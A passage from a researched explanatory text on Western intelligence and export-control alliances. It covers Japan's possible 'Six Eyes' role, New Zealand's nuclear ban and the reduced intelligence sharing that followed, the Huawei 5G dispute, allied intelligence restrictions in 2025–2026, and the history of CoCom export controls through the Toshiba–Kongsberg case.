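Japan at first stayed out of the wider groups. In March 2007 the NSA recorded that Japan had refused to join the Pacific forum because "unintended disclosure of its participation would be too high a risk", according to The Intercept. In an NSA interview, *What Are the Japanese Like as SIGINTers* (2008), the agency's representative in Tokyo praised the Japanese as accomplished technical analysts and a good bilateral partner, but said they treated signals intelligence as their most sensitive programme and were very reluctant to work in larger groups, or even with other parts of their own government.

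By 2020 some Japanese politicians wanted closer ties with the Five Eyes. Taro Kono, then defence minister, said Japan could move close enough to the group for people to speak of "Six Eyes". Boris Johnson, the British prime minister, welcomed the idea. In December a bipartisan American group led by Richard Armitage and Joseph Nye, two former officials with long experience of Japan, urged the American and Japanese governments to work towards it.

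Japan already took part in some exchanges beyond its bilateral one with the United States. From 2018 the Five Eyes discussed Chinese and Russian activity with Japan, Germany and France, and they shared information about North Korea's military with Japan, South Korea and France. The press called both arrangements versions of "Five Eyes Plus", though neither gave the additional countries second-party status.

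In 2021, a US House subcommittee called for widening the Five Eyes "circle of trust" to like-minded democracies, in language written for the annual defence bill. In the same text, it asked the director of national intelligence to report on the benefits and risks of including Germany, India, Japan and South Korea. Congress had no power to admit new members on behalf of the other four.

Security was the main objection to Japan. Yasuhiro Nakasone, prime minister in the 1980s, called the country a "spy paradise", and the phrase has stuck, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *New intelligence body meets in 'spy paradise' Japan* (2026). In 2023 the Washington Post reported that Chinese military hackers had penetrated Japan's classified defence networks in 2020, and that the NSA's director had flown to Tokyo to warn the government. A partner with such weaknesses could lose other countries' secrets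 even if no official meant to leak them.

Japan has responded with a series of laws. A 2013 law let ministries designate sensitive information about defence, diplomacy, espionage and terrorism as secret and screen the people who handle it, and made leaks punishable by up to ten years in prison. A 2024 law extended security clearances to sensitive economic information and to more company employees, and took effect in May 2025. That month parliament also passed a law on "active cyber defence" that lets the government analyse some data about internet traffic and disable attackers' servers.

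These laws leave gaps. *Re-Establishing Japan's Intelligence Capability* (2026), from the London defence institute RUSI, quotes an expert who criticises the secrets law for protecting only information that an agency has actively designated. The law does not criminalise working as a clandestine agent for a foreign power or taking money from a foreign intelligence service.

Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's government is trying to close them in three stages. In May 2026 parliament created a National Intelligence Council, which she chairs, and a National Intelligence Bureau to coordinate the work of the police, the ministries and the armed forces. The bureau first met on 31 July. The government planned an anti-espionage law for later in 2026, and RUSI expects it to set up a foreign intelligence service in 2027. The anti-espionage law is the most contentious stage, because counter-espionage inside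 Japan raises fears of political abuse. Both houses attached resolutions to the May law calling for privacy and political neutrality.

The Five Eyes governments have encouraged the reforms. From late 2025, Britain and Australia told Japanese officials that they would help if Japan was serious, and the other three governments also made contact, according to *‘일본판 CIA’ 현실화에 파이브 아이즈 러브콜… 日, ‘제6의 눈’ 되나*, a report in South Korea's Segye Ilbo on an article in Japan's Sankei Shimbun. The Sankei article described these contacts as a possible route to Japan becoming a "sixth eye". None of the five is reported to have offered membership, and Japan has not announced an application. *The Implications of Japan’s New National Intelligence Bureau* (Martin, 2026) describes the bureau as an early step that creates opportunities for deeper cooperation.

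### Congress in 2026

American lawmakers have recently paid more attention to protecting existing partnerships than to adding members. Intelligence Online, a trade publication, links this to allies' doubts about Washington's reliability. The *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which the Senate Intelligence Committee reported in May, would make intelligence cooperation in the Indo-Pacific a policy priority. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, the director of national intelligence would work with Five Eyes members and other allies, including Japan and the Philippines. The bill also covers cooperation with India, Eastern Mirror reports. Japan would therefore be one of several priority partners, and the membership of the Five Eyes would not change.

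The same bill would give Israel something more definite. The administration would have to expand intelligence sharing with Israel, and could suspend or reduce it only after documenting a "specific and identifiable national security concern" and notifying Congress. Jewish Insider's *Senate defense bill includes U.S.-Israel defense tech cooperation provision* (2026) reports that the bill would also widen sharing with other countries in the Abraham Accords, the agreements that normalised relations between Israel and several Arab states. It would exclude any country that the administration finds to be cooperating with an American adversary on intelligence, defence or technology. A third party could gain some legal protection for its access without joining the Five Eyes, although a future Congress could repeal that protection.

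In August, the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) recommended that the full Senate pass the bill. By then, the House committee had approved its own version, according to ExecutiveGov. Congress often folds intelligence bills into the annual defence bill, which was also unfinished in mid-October. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the defence bill passed by the full House with the Senate committee's draft at that point.

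### Should Japan join formally?

The case for formal entry rests partly on Japan's location near China, Russia and North Korea. RUSI argues that intelligence collected there would improve Britain's picture of the region. Regular access would also help Japan in a way that exchanges on selected subjects cannot, because an agency cannot request a report that it does not know exists. And the prospect of membership might help Takaichi's government argue at home for an anti-espionage law, much as losing access to American secrets pushed Australia to found ASIO in 1949.

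Membership would not guarantee any of this. The embargo on Australia showed that a country inside the arrangement could still lose access, and Obama's 2014 statement means even a full member could not count on a formal no-spy promise. Japan would also have to share more than it does now. In 2008 the NSA's representative described a habit of guarding signals intelligence from other Japanese agencies. That habit would fit badly with routine exchange among six countries. The new bureau is meant to change such habits, but it has existed only since July.

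Cooperation by subject is easier to adjust than membership. The Five Eyes can share more with Japan on North Korean missiles or Chinese hacking while withholding methods that a breach in Tokyo would expose. They can share more as Japan's security improves and less after a leak, as the NSA did with India. Cooperation by subject also avoids the precedent that Washington feared in 2014. If Japan were admitted, South Korea, Germany and India, which the congressional language of 2021 named alongside it, could each ask why they remained outside.

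The drawback is that Japan would take on the expense and political difficulty of reform without knowing what it would receive in return. Each new exchange would depend on whether Washington was willing at the time and, for jointly produced material, on the consent of other members. The Five Eyes could reduce that uncertainty by agreeing in advance which subjects they would share with Japan once it had passed the anti-espionage law or secured particular networks. Because the reforms are so recent, this seems a better next step than full membership. The case for membership would be stronger if Japan handled the wider exchange securely for several years and its agencies learned to share with one another.

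## Members in dispute: New Zealand's nuclear ban, Huawei and the quarrels of 2025–2026

The Five Eyes have never expelled a member, although their governments have quarrelled badly enough to make expulsion conceivable. Instead, when a member breaks with the others, they may withhold particular kinds of intelligence from it or threaten to. The United States withheld some intelligence from New Zealand in 1985, after New Zealand refused to admit ships that might carry nuclear weapons. In 2019 and 2020, American officials threatened to restrict sharing with allies that let the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei supply their 5G networks. Since 2025, some of Washington's partners have begun to limit the intelligence they share with the United States.

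### New Zealand bans nuclear ships

David Lange's Labour Party came to power in New Zealand in July 1984, promising to keep nuclear weapons out of the country. The US Navy would not confirm or deny whether any particular ship carried them, so the policy in effect shut out every American ship that could. In February 1985 Lange's government turned down a visit by the destroyer USS *Buchanan* for that reason. According to Te Ara, the country's official online encyclopedia, many New Zealanders, perhaps most, wanted to be nuclear-free and also stay in ANZUS, the 1951 defence treaty with Australia and the United States. The Reagan administration insisted they could not have both.

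Later that month William Brown, a State Department official, met Lange in Los Angeles and told him how the United States would respond to the ban. According to Lange, quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Lange Says U.S. Cuts Back New Zealand Military Ties*, the United States would end joint exercises, share less raw military intelligence and phase out its training of New Zealand officers, but it promised to keep passing on any intelligence important to New Zealand's own security. Lange saw the cuts as an attempt to deter other countries from following New Zealand's example.

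President Ronald Reagan reviewed the measures that October and kept them. In his directive, the National Security Council's *U.S. Policy on the New Zealand Port Access Issue* (1985), he judged that they had shown New Zealand it could not have the benefits of being a good ally without the responsibilities. He also ended New Zealand's access to the favourable treatment in arms sales that the United States gave its closest allies, but still classed the country as a friendly nation.

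When Lange introduced a bill in December 1985 to write the ban into law, American officials warned that the law would almost certainly end New Zealand's place in ANZUS. A Defence Department official quoted in the digitised newspaper archive Papers Past conceded that Washington did not need New Zealand's four frigates or its ports for its own security, but said "we want to remind allies that a treaty is a treaty".

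Secretary of State George Shultz appealed to Lange again in June 1986. Afterwards he told reporters, "We part company as friends, but we part company", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to End Defense of N. Zealand*. In August the United States formally suspended its security obligations to New Zealand "pending adequate corrective measures". NZPA's *U.S. suspends treaty tie* reported that the United States and Australia would take New Zealand back if it changed its policy. Australia sided with the United States over the ships but kept its defence ties with both countries, so the treaty survived without the link between the United States and New Zealand.

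The *New Zealand Nuclear Free Zone, Disarmament, and Arms Control Act 1987* came into force on 8 June 1987. Section 9, reproduced in the legal database NZLII, allows the prime minister to admit foreign warships only if satisfied that they carry no nuclear explosive devices. The US Congress responded with the Broomfield Act, a largely symbolic measure that downgraded New Zealand from ally to friend. Prime Minister David Lange said that if the ban ended the country's security alliance, that was a "price we are prepared to pay", according to NZHistory, a government history website.

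### What Washington stopped sharing

Officials on both sides described the break in intelligence sharing as complete, which went further than Lange's account and is contradicted by later evidence on signals intelligence. Sir Ewan Jamieson, New Zealand's chief of defence staff at the time, later wrote that the flow of American information "was terminated". In June 1986 a senior US official told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that the United States had stopped sharing intelligence data.

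The investigative journalist Nicky Hager gives a very different account in his book *Secret Power*, whose opening the Federation of American Scientists has put online as *Chapter One*. He writes that Washington considerably reduced the military intelligence it shared with New Zealand but kept sharing most other intelligence. A few days before Lange's meeting in Los Angeles, Warren Tucker called New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB), from the NSA, where he was its liaison officer. He warned that the announcement was coming but said his own position was secure. An NSA employee, Glen Singleton, directed the GCSB's policy and planning from 1984 to 1987, throughout the dispute.

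Reports kept arriving at the GCSB's communications centre, but staff noticed that they no longer carried the routing indicators that showed where they came from and where they were going. Hager infers that Washington wanted no document that could be used to prove New Zealand had got away with its policy. The indicators reappeared once the public argument had cooled.

An internal document partly supports him. In 2006 the GCSB's top-secret annual report for 1985–86 turned up among Lange's papers in the national archives. The NZ Herald reported that less intelligence came from the United States that year, but the total volume of overseas reports rose by 33 per cent. The total doesn't measure how useful the reports were, and other partners may have supplied the increase. Colin Hanson, the GCSB's director at the time of the report, described relations with the Americans as "a mixed state of official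 cautiousness and private cordiality". In a response to media commentary, Warren Tucker, by then the GCSB's director, acknowledged the accidental disclosure but disputed some of the inferences journalists had drawn from it.

Hanson also wrote a draft history after he retired, which Filer (2019) used as a source for *Signals Intelligence in New Zealand during the Cold War*. Hanson recalled that "powerful voices in Washington" had favoured a complete break in intelligence ties. The NSA's director, Lincoln Faurer, was among those who argued against damaging the five-nation arrangement, and it survived. Even so, Filer concludes that the United States significantly reduced New Zealand's access to signals intelligence, a deeper cut than Hager describes. The NSA reportedly asked the other members to remove American content from what they gave the GCSB, and the GCSB lost its place at an allied conference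 on signals intelligence in the Far East.

New Zealand meanwhile kept supplying its partners with intelligence. In 1985–86 its Tangimoana station intercepted 165,174 messages from French, Soviet, Japanese and other targets, some of them in countries of little direct interest to New Zealand. New Zealand could also still ask its partners for help. After French agents bombed the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbour in July 1985, the GCSB, which had had no warning of the attack, asked the NSA and GCHQ to monitor particular telephone addresses in Paris.

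Some New Zealand intelligence officials suspected that the Americans had known of the plot and kept quiet as a punishment. Battersby and Ball (2023) leave the question open in *The Phantom Eye*, but point out that the French service was experienced in covert operations and took precautions that would have made the plot hard to detect.

Battersby and Ball also compare historians' and journalists' accounts of the cut, which conflict. Jeffrey Richelson and Desmond Ball wrote in 1990 that American intelligence for New Zealand had "virtually ceased". John Ferris, GCHQ's authorised historian, considers New Zealand to have been mostly expelled from the arrangement until 2006. Richard Aldrich, who has also written about GCHQ, argues that the British and Australian agencies undermined the American ban by supplying their own signals intelligence, and that even the NSA quietly helped. Corey Pfluke claims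 that it was New Zealand that stopped sharing, which is hard to reconcile with Filer's evidence that the GCSB continued to pass on its intercepts.

The Australian journalist Greg Sheridan described in 2006 how the restrictions worked. New Zealand still received a range of signals intelligence, but very little American human intelligence or assessment, and nothing on military operations unless its own forces were taking part, as in Afghanistan. Australian agencies housed New Zealand and American liaison officers in separate sections and briefed them separately. Officials began to use a new category, "four eyes only", for material that every member except New Zealand could see.

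Most of these accounts are consistent if Washington cut off most military intelligence and finished assessments but only part of the signals intelligence. Nobody outside government can yet check this, because New Zealand's agencies have released hardly any of their historical records.

### A restoration that took 24 years

The cut encouraged New Zealand to build up its own intelligence collection. Lange's government gave the GCSB more money and staff, and in 1987 it decided to build a station at Waihopai to intercept satellite communications. Lange presented the station as a way for New Zealand to stand "on its own two feet". Hager counters that officials had misled Lange and always intended to connect it to the Five Eyes network. Accounts differ on whether Australia helped to build it or the NSA paid for it. Waihopai opened in 1989. Battersby and Ball point out that it made New Zealand more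 valuable to the other four members while the political dispute was still unresolved.

The best-documented date for New Zealand's full return is 29 August 2009, though historians often give 2006. The US embassy in Wellington gave the 2009 date in a January 2010 briefing for Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, which appears in Scoop's *Cablegate*. Access probably returned in stages. In an October 2008 cable, also published by Scoop, a New Zealand official was already welcoming "recent strides in imagery sharing" and calling his country "well past the military issues" of earlier years.

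The two governments had agreed to keep the 2009 restoration quiet, but Clinton mentioned it at a press conference that October, the NZ Herald reports. Her officials then told her to treat the subject as a "no comment" issue. John Key, New Zealand's prime minister, defended the secrecy, saying his government does not comment on national security, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Key defends secrecy around closer US ties*. In 1985 Washington had let the world believe that the cut was total. Publicity had helped because the punishment was meant partly to warn other allies, and announcing the restoration would have weakened that warning.

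Military ties recovered in a similar way. The National Bureau of Asian Research (2014) traces the recovery to the early 2000s, when New Zealand sent special forces to Afghanistan, and describes relations as almost completely normal by June 2014, when a New Zealand naval ship docked at the American base in Hawaii. The nuclear ban was still in force in 2016 when, according to Marett, an Australian naval officer, an American warship entered New Zealand waters for the first time in 30 years.

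New Zealand never took the "corrective measures" that Washington demanded. In 1989, 52% of New Zealanders said they would rather break defence ties than admit nuclear-armed ships, and the conservative National Party accepted the ban the following year. Wayne Mapp, a former National defence minister, recalls that relations with Washington improved after his party removed any doubt about its position in 2006, because American officials stopped pressing for a review.

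The question came up again in 2026, because Australia is to acquire nuclear-powered submarines through AUKUS. Chris Penk, New Zealand's defence minister, told a security summit in Singapore that it would be helpful to discuss whether nuclear propulsion was different from nuclear weapons. Prime Minister Christopher Luxon quickly ended the discussion, saying in June that the nuclear-free position "won't be changing while I'm prime minister", according to Asia Pacific Report's *Non-negotiable*.

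### Huawei: five governments and the same equipment

The dispute over Huawei concerned the security of the members' own networks. American officials feared that China could use its companies' equipment to spy on or disrupt allied communications, and a 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to support state intelligence work. The United States had already kept Huawei out of most of its own networks. The other four members had access to much of the same intelligence but acted at different times and restricted Huawei to different degrees.

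| Date | Government | Decision on 5G |
|---|---|---|
| 23 August 2018 | Australia | Excluded suppliers likely to be subject to a foreign government's "extrajudicial directions", which covered Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese company, without naming them |
| 28 November 2018 | New Zealand | The GCSB rejected one operator's plan to use Huawei equipment, without imposing a general ban |
| 28 January 2020 | United Kingdom | Kept Huawei out of the core of the network and capped its share of the outer parts at 35% |
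| 14 July 2020 | United Kingdom | Barred operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after 2020 and told them to remove what they had by the end of 2027 |
| 19 May 2022 | Canada | Announced that it would bar Huawei and ZTE and require operators to remove existing 5G equipment by June 2024 |

Australia and Britain disagreed about whether the most sensitive functions of a 5G network could be kept separate from the rest. In a mobile network, the core handles these functions, while an outer layer of masts and antennas connects to people's phones. Australian officials argued that 5G would spread sensitive functions outwards, so keeping Huawei out of the core would no longer protect the network. British officials thought they could maintain the separation and manage the remaining risk. They had inspected Huawei's products at a dedicated centre since 2010 and believed they knew the company's weaknesses,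 although the centre's oversight board had sharply criticised its engineering.

In February 2019 Mike Pompeo, the US secretary of state, said that if countries put Huawei equipment in critical systems, "we won't be able to share information with them". Other American officials repeated the warning over the following year. In January 2020 Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill to ban intelligence sharing with countries that used Huawei in their 5G networks, but Congress did not pass it. Shortly before Britain's first decision on Huawei, the head of MI5 said he had no reason to think that Britain would lose its intelligence relationship with the United States.

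London then admitted Huawei under the 35% cap, and Pompeo, who visited within days, spoke warmly of the Five Eyes. There is no public evidence that the United States reduced its sharing with Britain over the next six months, or with Canada, which did not decide on Huawei until 2022. The agencies could have kept small restrictions secret, as they did with much of what happened with New Zealand in 1985. But no American official announced that the government had carried out its threat, even though an announcement would have been the obvious way to warn other allies.

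The chip restrictions had more effect. On 15 May 2020 the US Commerce Department extended the foreign direct product rule to chips made abroad to Huawei's designs with American equipment or software, so Huawei could no longer count on its usual suppliers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, a part of GCHQ, reviewed the consequences and advised that Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar components, whose security the centre could not be confident of ensuring. Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible, gave this as the reason for the July ban.

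The timing and terms of the ban support his explanation. British ministers had known of the American threats for almost a year when they approved the cap, but they replaced it with a ban two months after the chip restrictions. They also gave operators more than seven years to remove installed equipment, which the restrictions did not affect. They would hardly have allowed until 2027 if they had expected to lose American intelligence or had just discovered that Huawei was spying.

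Ministers faced other pressures besides the chip restrictions. In March 2020, 38 Conservative MPs had rebelled against the government over Huawei, and relations with China were worsening over the pandemic and Hong Kong. The security centre's advice may have given ministers a respectable reason for a change that many in their party already wanted. The restrictions were also American pressure, but they worked by making Huawei a less reliable supplier, so Washington got its way without withholding intelligence from an ally.

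### Holding back from Washington, 2025–2026

In March 2025, the United States suspended intelligence support to Ukraine during a dispute over peace talks. American officials confirmed the halt, which lasted about a week. Ukraine was not a Five Eyes member, but it was fighting a war with American help, and the suspension again reminded America's allies of their dependence. The Atlantic Council (2026), a Washington research institute, reports that the decision shocked NATO members.

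The clearest public statement of allied caution came from the Netherlands, one of the Nine Eyes. In October 2025 the heads of its two intelligence services gave a joint interview to the newspaper De Volkskrant. Peter Reesink, who led the military service, confirmed that the Dutch sometimes no longer shared information with the Americans. Erik Akerboom, his civilian counterpart, said they now decided case by case what to share, and watched for the politicisation of intelligence and for human rights violations. Both men said it was the first time political developments within the United States had directly shaped Dutch intelligence ties. Neither revealed what his service had withheld.

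The British case is less certain. From September 2025 the American military attacked boats in the Caribbean and eastern Pacific that it accused of carrying drugs. By the time WBUR's *What the U.S. loses when our allies stop sharing intelligence* aired that November, 21 strikes had killed 83 people. Britain has territories in the Caribbean and had long helped the United States intercept smugglers there. CNN, relying on unnamed sources, reported that Britain had stopped sharing intelligence on suspected drug boats about a month earlier because British officials believed the strikes broke international law.

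Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, called CNN's report a "false story", but CNN stood by it. The British government said it does not comment on intelligence matters, while Yvette Cooper, the foreign secretary, suggested that Britain was still sharing intelligence with the United States. But Dan Lomas, an intelligence historian, told WBUR that Britain could be sharing as usual on most subjects while withholding information that might help the Americans target boats. Such a narrow restriction would also explain why both governments could easily play it down.

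President Gustavo Petro of Colombia, which is outside the Five Eyes, publicly ordered his security forces to suspend communications with American security agencies because of the strikes. His order is on record, whereas the evidence for the British restriction comes from unnamed officials. The evidence on Canada is weaker still. The Atlantic Council lists it with Britain and Colombia among countries that may have stopped or adjusted their sharing on suspected drug boats.

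In March 2026 the Atlantic Council judged that such signals were "not yet a sea change". It also reported that the United States had apparently not warned its NATO, Gulf and Asian allies before attacking Iran, and argued that such surprises could make partners less willing to share. By September, the council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* (2026) described a trend among allies towards greater autonomy in intelligence. These are an outside institute's judgements, and neither London nor Ottawa has announced a broad reduction in what it shares with Washington.

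### Why members suspend sharing instead of expelling one another

New Zealand and Washington quarrelled over defence obligations, and none of these accounts includes a claim that New Zealand mishandled secrets. The 1956 terms required the Commonwealth members to follow the joint security regulations to take part. New Zealand's ban broke what Washington regarded as an obligation under ANZUS, a separate treaty. The United States cut mainly military cooperation and military intelligence, so it could punish New Zealand in the area of the dispute and still receive New Zealand's intercepts.

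Expulsion would also have created a security problem. A former member would still know its partners' methods and targets but would have less reason to protect them than a suspended member, which still has some access to lose and may hope to regain the rest. The risk was real in 1985, since Soviet intelligence stepped up its activity in New Zealand after the rupture, according to Battersby and Ball.

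Partial suspension has a mixed record of changing allies' policies, though. The 1948 embargo helped push Australia to found a security service, and Australia regained full access after about five years. New Zealand lost less access and waited much longer to regain it, yet kept its ban. Australia could meet the American demand by reforming its administration, whereas Lange would have had to abandon a popular election promise. In the Huawei dispute, Britain went ahead with Huawei despite the threat. Washington may have cared more about deterring other allies than about changing New Zealand's policy, but nobody knows how many of them would otherwise have copied the ban.

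Members also differ in how much damage they can do by withholding intelligence. In the 1980s the GCSB acknowledged that it could not cope if it lost all American help with collection. Britain can stop reporting on drug boats with little harm to itself, but if it stopped sharing altogether, it would probably lose American intelligence that it could not replace. The smaller members' most practical option is therefore to withhold information only when it would be put to a particular use they consider unlawful. The United States can threaten much more, but it also depends on its partners' listening posts and expertise, so carrying out a broad threat would damage its own intelligence too.

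## CoCom: Western export controls and the China differential, 1949–1994

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) was the main Western export-control coalition of the Cold War. From 1950 to 1994, its members met in Paris to agree on which goods and technologies they would all restrict for sale to the Soviet Union, its allies and China. CoCom's membership differed considerably from that of the Five Eyes. Italy, West Germany and Japan all joined within its first four years, while Australia joined only in 1989 and New Zealand never joined.

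### Who joined, and why

The National Academies trace the policy behind CoCom to NATO's decision in the early 1950s to rely on superior weapons technology. To keep its technological lead, the alliance had to stop its members' firms from selling that technology to its adversaries.

The United States introduced its own strict controls in 1948 and at first approached its allies one at a time. By mid-1949 it recognised that it needed a common arrangement. According to a chronology declassified by the CIA, it held informal talks in Paris that October with Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands and Belgium. Denmark and Norway sent observers in November, Canada attended in January 1950, and the group then decided to invite West Germany. Portugal joined in 1952, and Japan, Greece and Turkey in 1953, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study by the US Congress's Office of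 Technology Assessment (OTA). Spain followed in the 1980s. By 1987 CoCom comprised Japan and every NATO country except Iceland, according to the National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls*.

Countries could join CoCom without belonging to NATO. West Germany joined CoCom five years before it joined NATO, and Japan lay outside NATO's area. Both had industries that could have filled the orders other members refused. Australia and New Zealand had closer intelligence ties to Washington but made far fewer of the goods Moscow wanted, which probably explains why nobody hurried to admit them.

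Several European governments joined reluctantly because they doubted that the embargo was legal or feared for their neutrality. American money helped persuade them. By OTA's figures, the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid in 1949, largely through the Marshall Plan, while Western Europe's entire trade with Eastern Europe came to about $1.8 billion. In the Battle Act of 1951, Congress threatened to end aid to any country that shipped restricted goods to the communist bloc.

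No administration ever carried out the threat to cut off aid. The law allowed aid to continue where ending it would harm American security, and officials cited exceptions approved by CoCom to justify that judgment. The absence of penalties is therefore poor evidence that the allies complied. By 1955 the allies' trade with the East had overtaken American aid, much of which was by then military, yet no member left CoCom. In 1979 officials in Bonn and Paris still told OTA's researchers that CoCom was useful. Some of the German officials valued it because they thought Japan would otherwise be less careful about what it sold to Eastern Europe.

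### Secret lists and unanimous decisions

CoCom had no treaty, and OTA doubted that its founders had ever put their agreement in writing. Members were not legally obliged to follow its decisions. This informal arrangement suited governments that did not want to defend an embargo in parliament, notably Italy's, which faced a large Communist Party. In 1984 the United States dropped a campaign to give CoCom treaty status after West European delegates warned that their parliaments would not approve it, according to Tech Insider's *Cocom Feuds Over Trade to East Bloc*.

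The members kept three lists, covering munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods. They argued mostly about the industrial list, which held goods with both civilian and military uses, such as computers and jet engines. Its three parts covered goods that members would not sell without special permission, goods they could sell in limited quantities, and goods they could sell if they monitored how the buyer used them. CoCom never published the lists, but anyone could work out most of the industrial one by taking the American control list and removing the items marked as American-only. By one estimate, the embargo list grew from 86 items in 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, and had shrunk to 118 by July 1958.

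Adding an item to CoCom's control list, removing one or granting an exception required unanimity. The National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* (1987) defended the rule for additions but favored relaxing it for removals. A single objector could keep an item on the list after every other member had stopped believing in the restriction, and those members might then enforce it carelessly.

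Exceptions made the controls easier to accept. A firm that wanted to sell a listed item asked its own government, which took the request to the weekly meeting in Paris. Members rejected only 12 of 1,380 requests in 1974 and 31 of 1,087 in 1977. The United States objected to 30 of those 31, although it also submitted about half of all requests, partly because American firms dominated the computer market. A government could also declare a "national interest exception" and allow a sale despite an objection. An American official told OTA that members had done so only about 12 times in 30 years. Governments more often settled awkward cases privately with each other, without bringing them to CoCom.

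### The China differential

In 1952 members created a separate China Committee, ChinCom, to administer restrictions on China that were stricter than those on the Soviet Union. This gap became known as the China differential. It widened in August 1954, when members cut the Soviet embargo list from about 265 items to 170 without a matching cut for China.

Many CoCom members disliked the China differential. An American paper declassified by the CIA attributes most of the pressure for change to Britain, Japan, France and West Germany, whose trading firms wanted access to the Chinese market. Those four, along with Norway, Denmark and Portugal, also objected on principle to judging China by different criteria. Britain had recognised the communist government in January 1950 to protect its commercial interests, and it traded with China through Hong Kong (Gong 2025, *Computers for China*). In January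 1956, according to the CIA's *Summary Report and Recommendations*, Britain told Washington that it wanted to end the whole differential within a year.

The Americans agreed to review the China list but insisted on keeping a differential. Meanwhile, other governments increasingly used exceptions. The value of embargoed goods they proposed to ship to China rose from $3 million in 1954 to $10 million in 1955 and more than $79 million in 1956, according to Kalijarvi's *Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Economic Affairs*. In spring 1957, the British ambassador, Caccia, warned Washington that more than 100 members of parliament from both sides had backed a motion deploring the damage to British exports (*Letter From the British Ambassador*).

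On 30 May 1957 Britain adopted the same control list for China as for the Soviet Union. A few days later, President Dwight Eisenhower conceded at a news conference that he saw little advantage in the United States keeping the differential, according to the editors' notes to Macmillan's *Letter From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower*. Other members also relaxed their controls, and the differential ended within the year. Only the United States kept a total embargo on China, which lasted until 1971 and shut American firms out of the market while China bought from their competitors.

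The differential returned in the late 1960s, after China had begun testing nuclear weapons. Members made it easier to license exports to the Soviet Union but withheld the simpler procedure from China for 42 items. In 1968 the American delegation argued that China should receive none of the computers on CoCom's list, because they could improve warheads and missile guidance. Japan told Washington that tighter computer controls on China were unacceptable, and Britain proposed relaxing the rules for civilian machines. After President Richard Nixon opened relations with China, American officials realised that the differential was hurting American exporters most, because the embargo restricted the most advanced computers first and those were American. By March 1975 members had removed every item from the differential except computers.

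A French sale shows how slowly the remaining controls worked. In 1975 the French subsidiary of an American firm, Control Data Corporation, asked permission to sell China a Cyber 172 computer for finding offshore oil. Washington wanted assurances that the Chinese military would not use it, but China refused intrusive inspections. The parties agreed that a company technician would stay on site for 18 months with restricted access to the machine. The United States withdrew its objection in October 1976, and the computer arrived in September 1979.

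By then Washington had begun to favour China as a counterweight to Moscow. In February 1979 the State Department advised allies to discuss sensitive sales to China with Washington privately and at the highest level, and not to raise special arrangements for China in CoCom. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December, the United States openly proposed that CoCom treat China more leniently than the Soviet Union. Members agreed in principle in the spring of 1980, though Denmark, Portugal and the Netherlands insisted that no other country should receive the same treatment. In 1985 CoCom members approved faster handling of exceptions for China.

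West German officials had told OTA in 1979 that a differential in China's favour might destroy CoCom, but CoCom survived it, as it had survived the earlier quarrel. Members could disagree about China for 30 years because they still agreed to keep weapons and the most sensitive technology from the Soviet Union, and because a government that departed from the group's policy on one target remained a member. But this tolerance weakened the embargo on China, because once Britain was willing to sell China an item, its competitors gained little by refusing.

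### The cooperating neutrals

Sweden and Switzerland came through the Second World War with their industries intact and could make much of what CoCom members refused to sell. Neither would join, because membership would have contradicted its neutrality. Jensen-Eriksen (2019) shows in *No room for neutrality?* that the United States still got much of what it wanted from them by restricting their access to American supplies.

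In October 1950 Sweden agreed to stop re-exports of Western strategic goods to the Soviet Union. The United States wanted more, and delayed sales of strategic materials to Sweden until it unofficially promised in June 1951 to avoid selling its own strategic goods to the East where possible. Switzerland had already limited such exports to their 1949–50 level. After the United States blocked many Swiss purchases, Switzerland accepted tighter limits in the Hotz-Linder agreement of July 1951, which the two sides never put in writing.

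Finland and Austria had less freedom. Finland bordered the Soviet Union and owed it war reparations, while Soviet troops occupied part of Austria until 1955. Officials in both countries quietly helped the Americans prevent re-exports, but Finland refused to stop selling its own tankers and copper to the Soviet Union. Fear of American retaliation was one motive for cooperating, but many Finnish industrialists were also strongly anti-communist and wanted to show that they belonged to the West.

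This outer ring had advantages and drawbacks. During the Korean War the neutrals supplied roughly half of what non-communist countries exported to socialist Europe, and at the end of the 1950s their share was still close to 40%. But each neutral country negotiated with Washington alone and had to keep proving that it was reliable. Polish buyers who could not get ball bearings from Sweden bought them from NATO countries instead. Denmark, a full member, could resist American demands alongside other small members and kept a relatively independent trade policy.

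By the 1980s American law offered countries whose controls matched CoCom's the same treatment as members when they applied to buy American technology. The National Academies report that CoCom officials sorted about 20 non-member countries by their aims and the quality of their controls. The officials judged that South Korea shared CoCom's objectives but lacked adequate controls, whereas Sweden, Switzerland, Austria and Ireland did not share its objectives but applied some controls. By 1987 no agreement with a non-member had come close to meeting all the American conditions. The European neutrals generally controlled goods from CoCom countries but not their own products.

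### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The most famous breach involved companies from two member states, Japan and Norway. In April 1981 a Soviet trading organisation linked to the KGB agreed to buy four milling machines from Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba, for $17.4 million. King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg case* describes the machines as two storeys high, able to move along nine axes at once and shape propellers 30 feet across. Smoother propellers make submarines quieter and harder to find. Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that it was exporting a simpler model, which CoCom did not restrict, to a civilian facility. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computer controls. The Soviet Union received the equipment in 1983 and 1984, but the affair became public only in 1987.

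Japan's trade ministry barred Toshiba Machine from trading with CoCom's target countries for a year, the harshest administrative penalty available according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. A court also convicted the company and two of its executives. The US Senate wanted to ban imports of Toshiba goods for up to five years, but in the end the US government stopped buying certain Toshiba products until the end of 1991.

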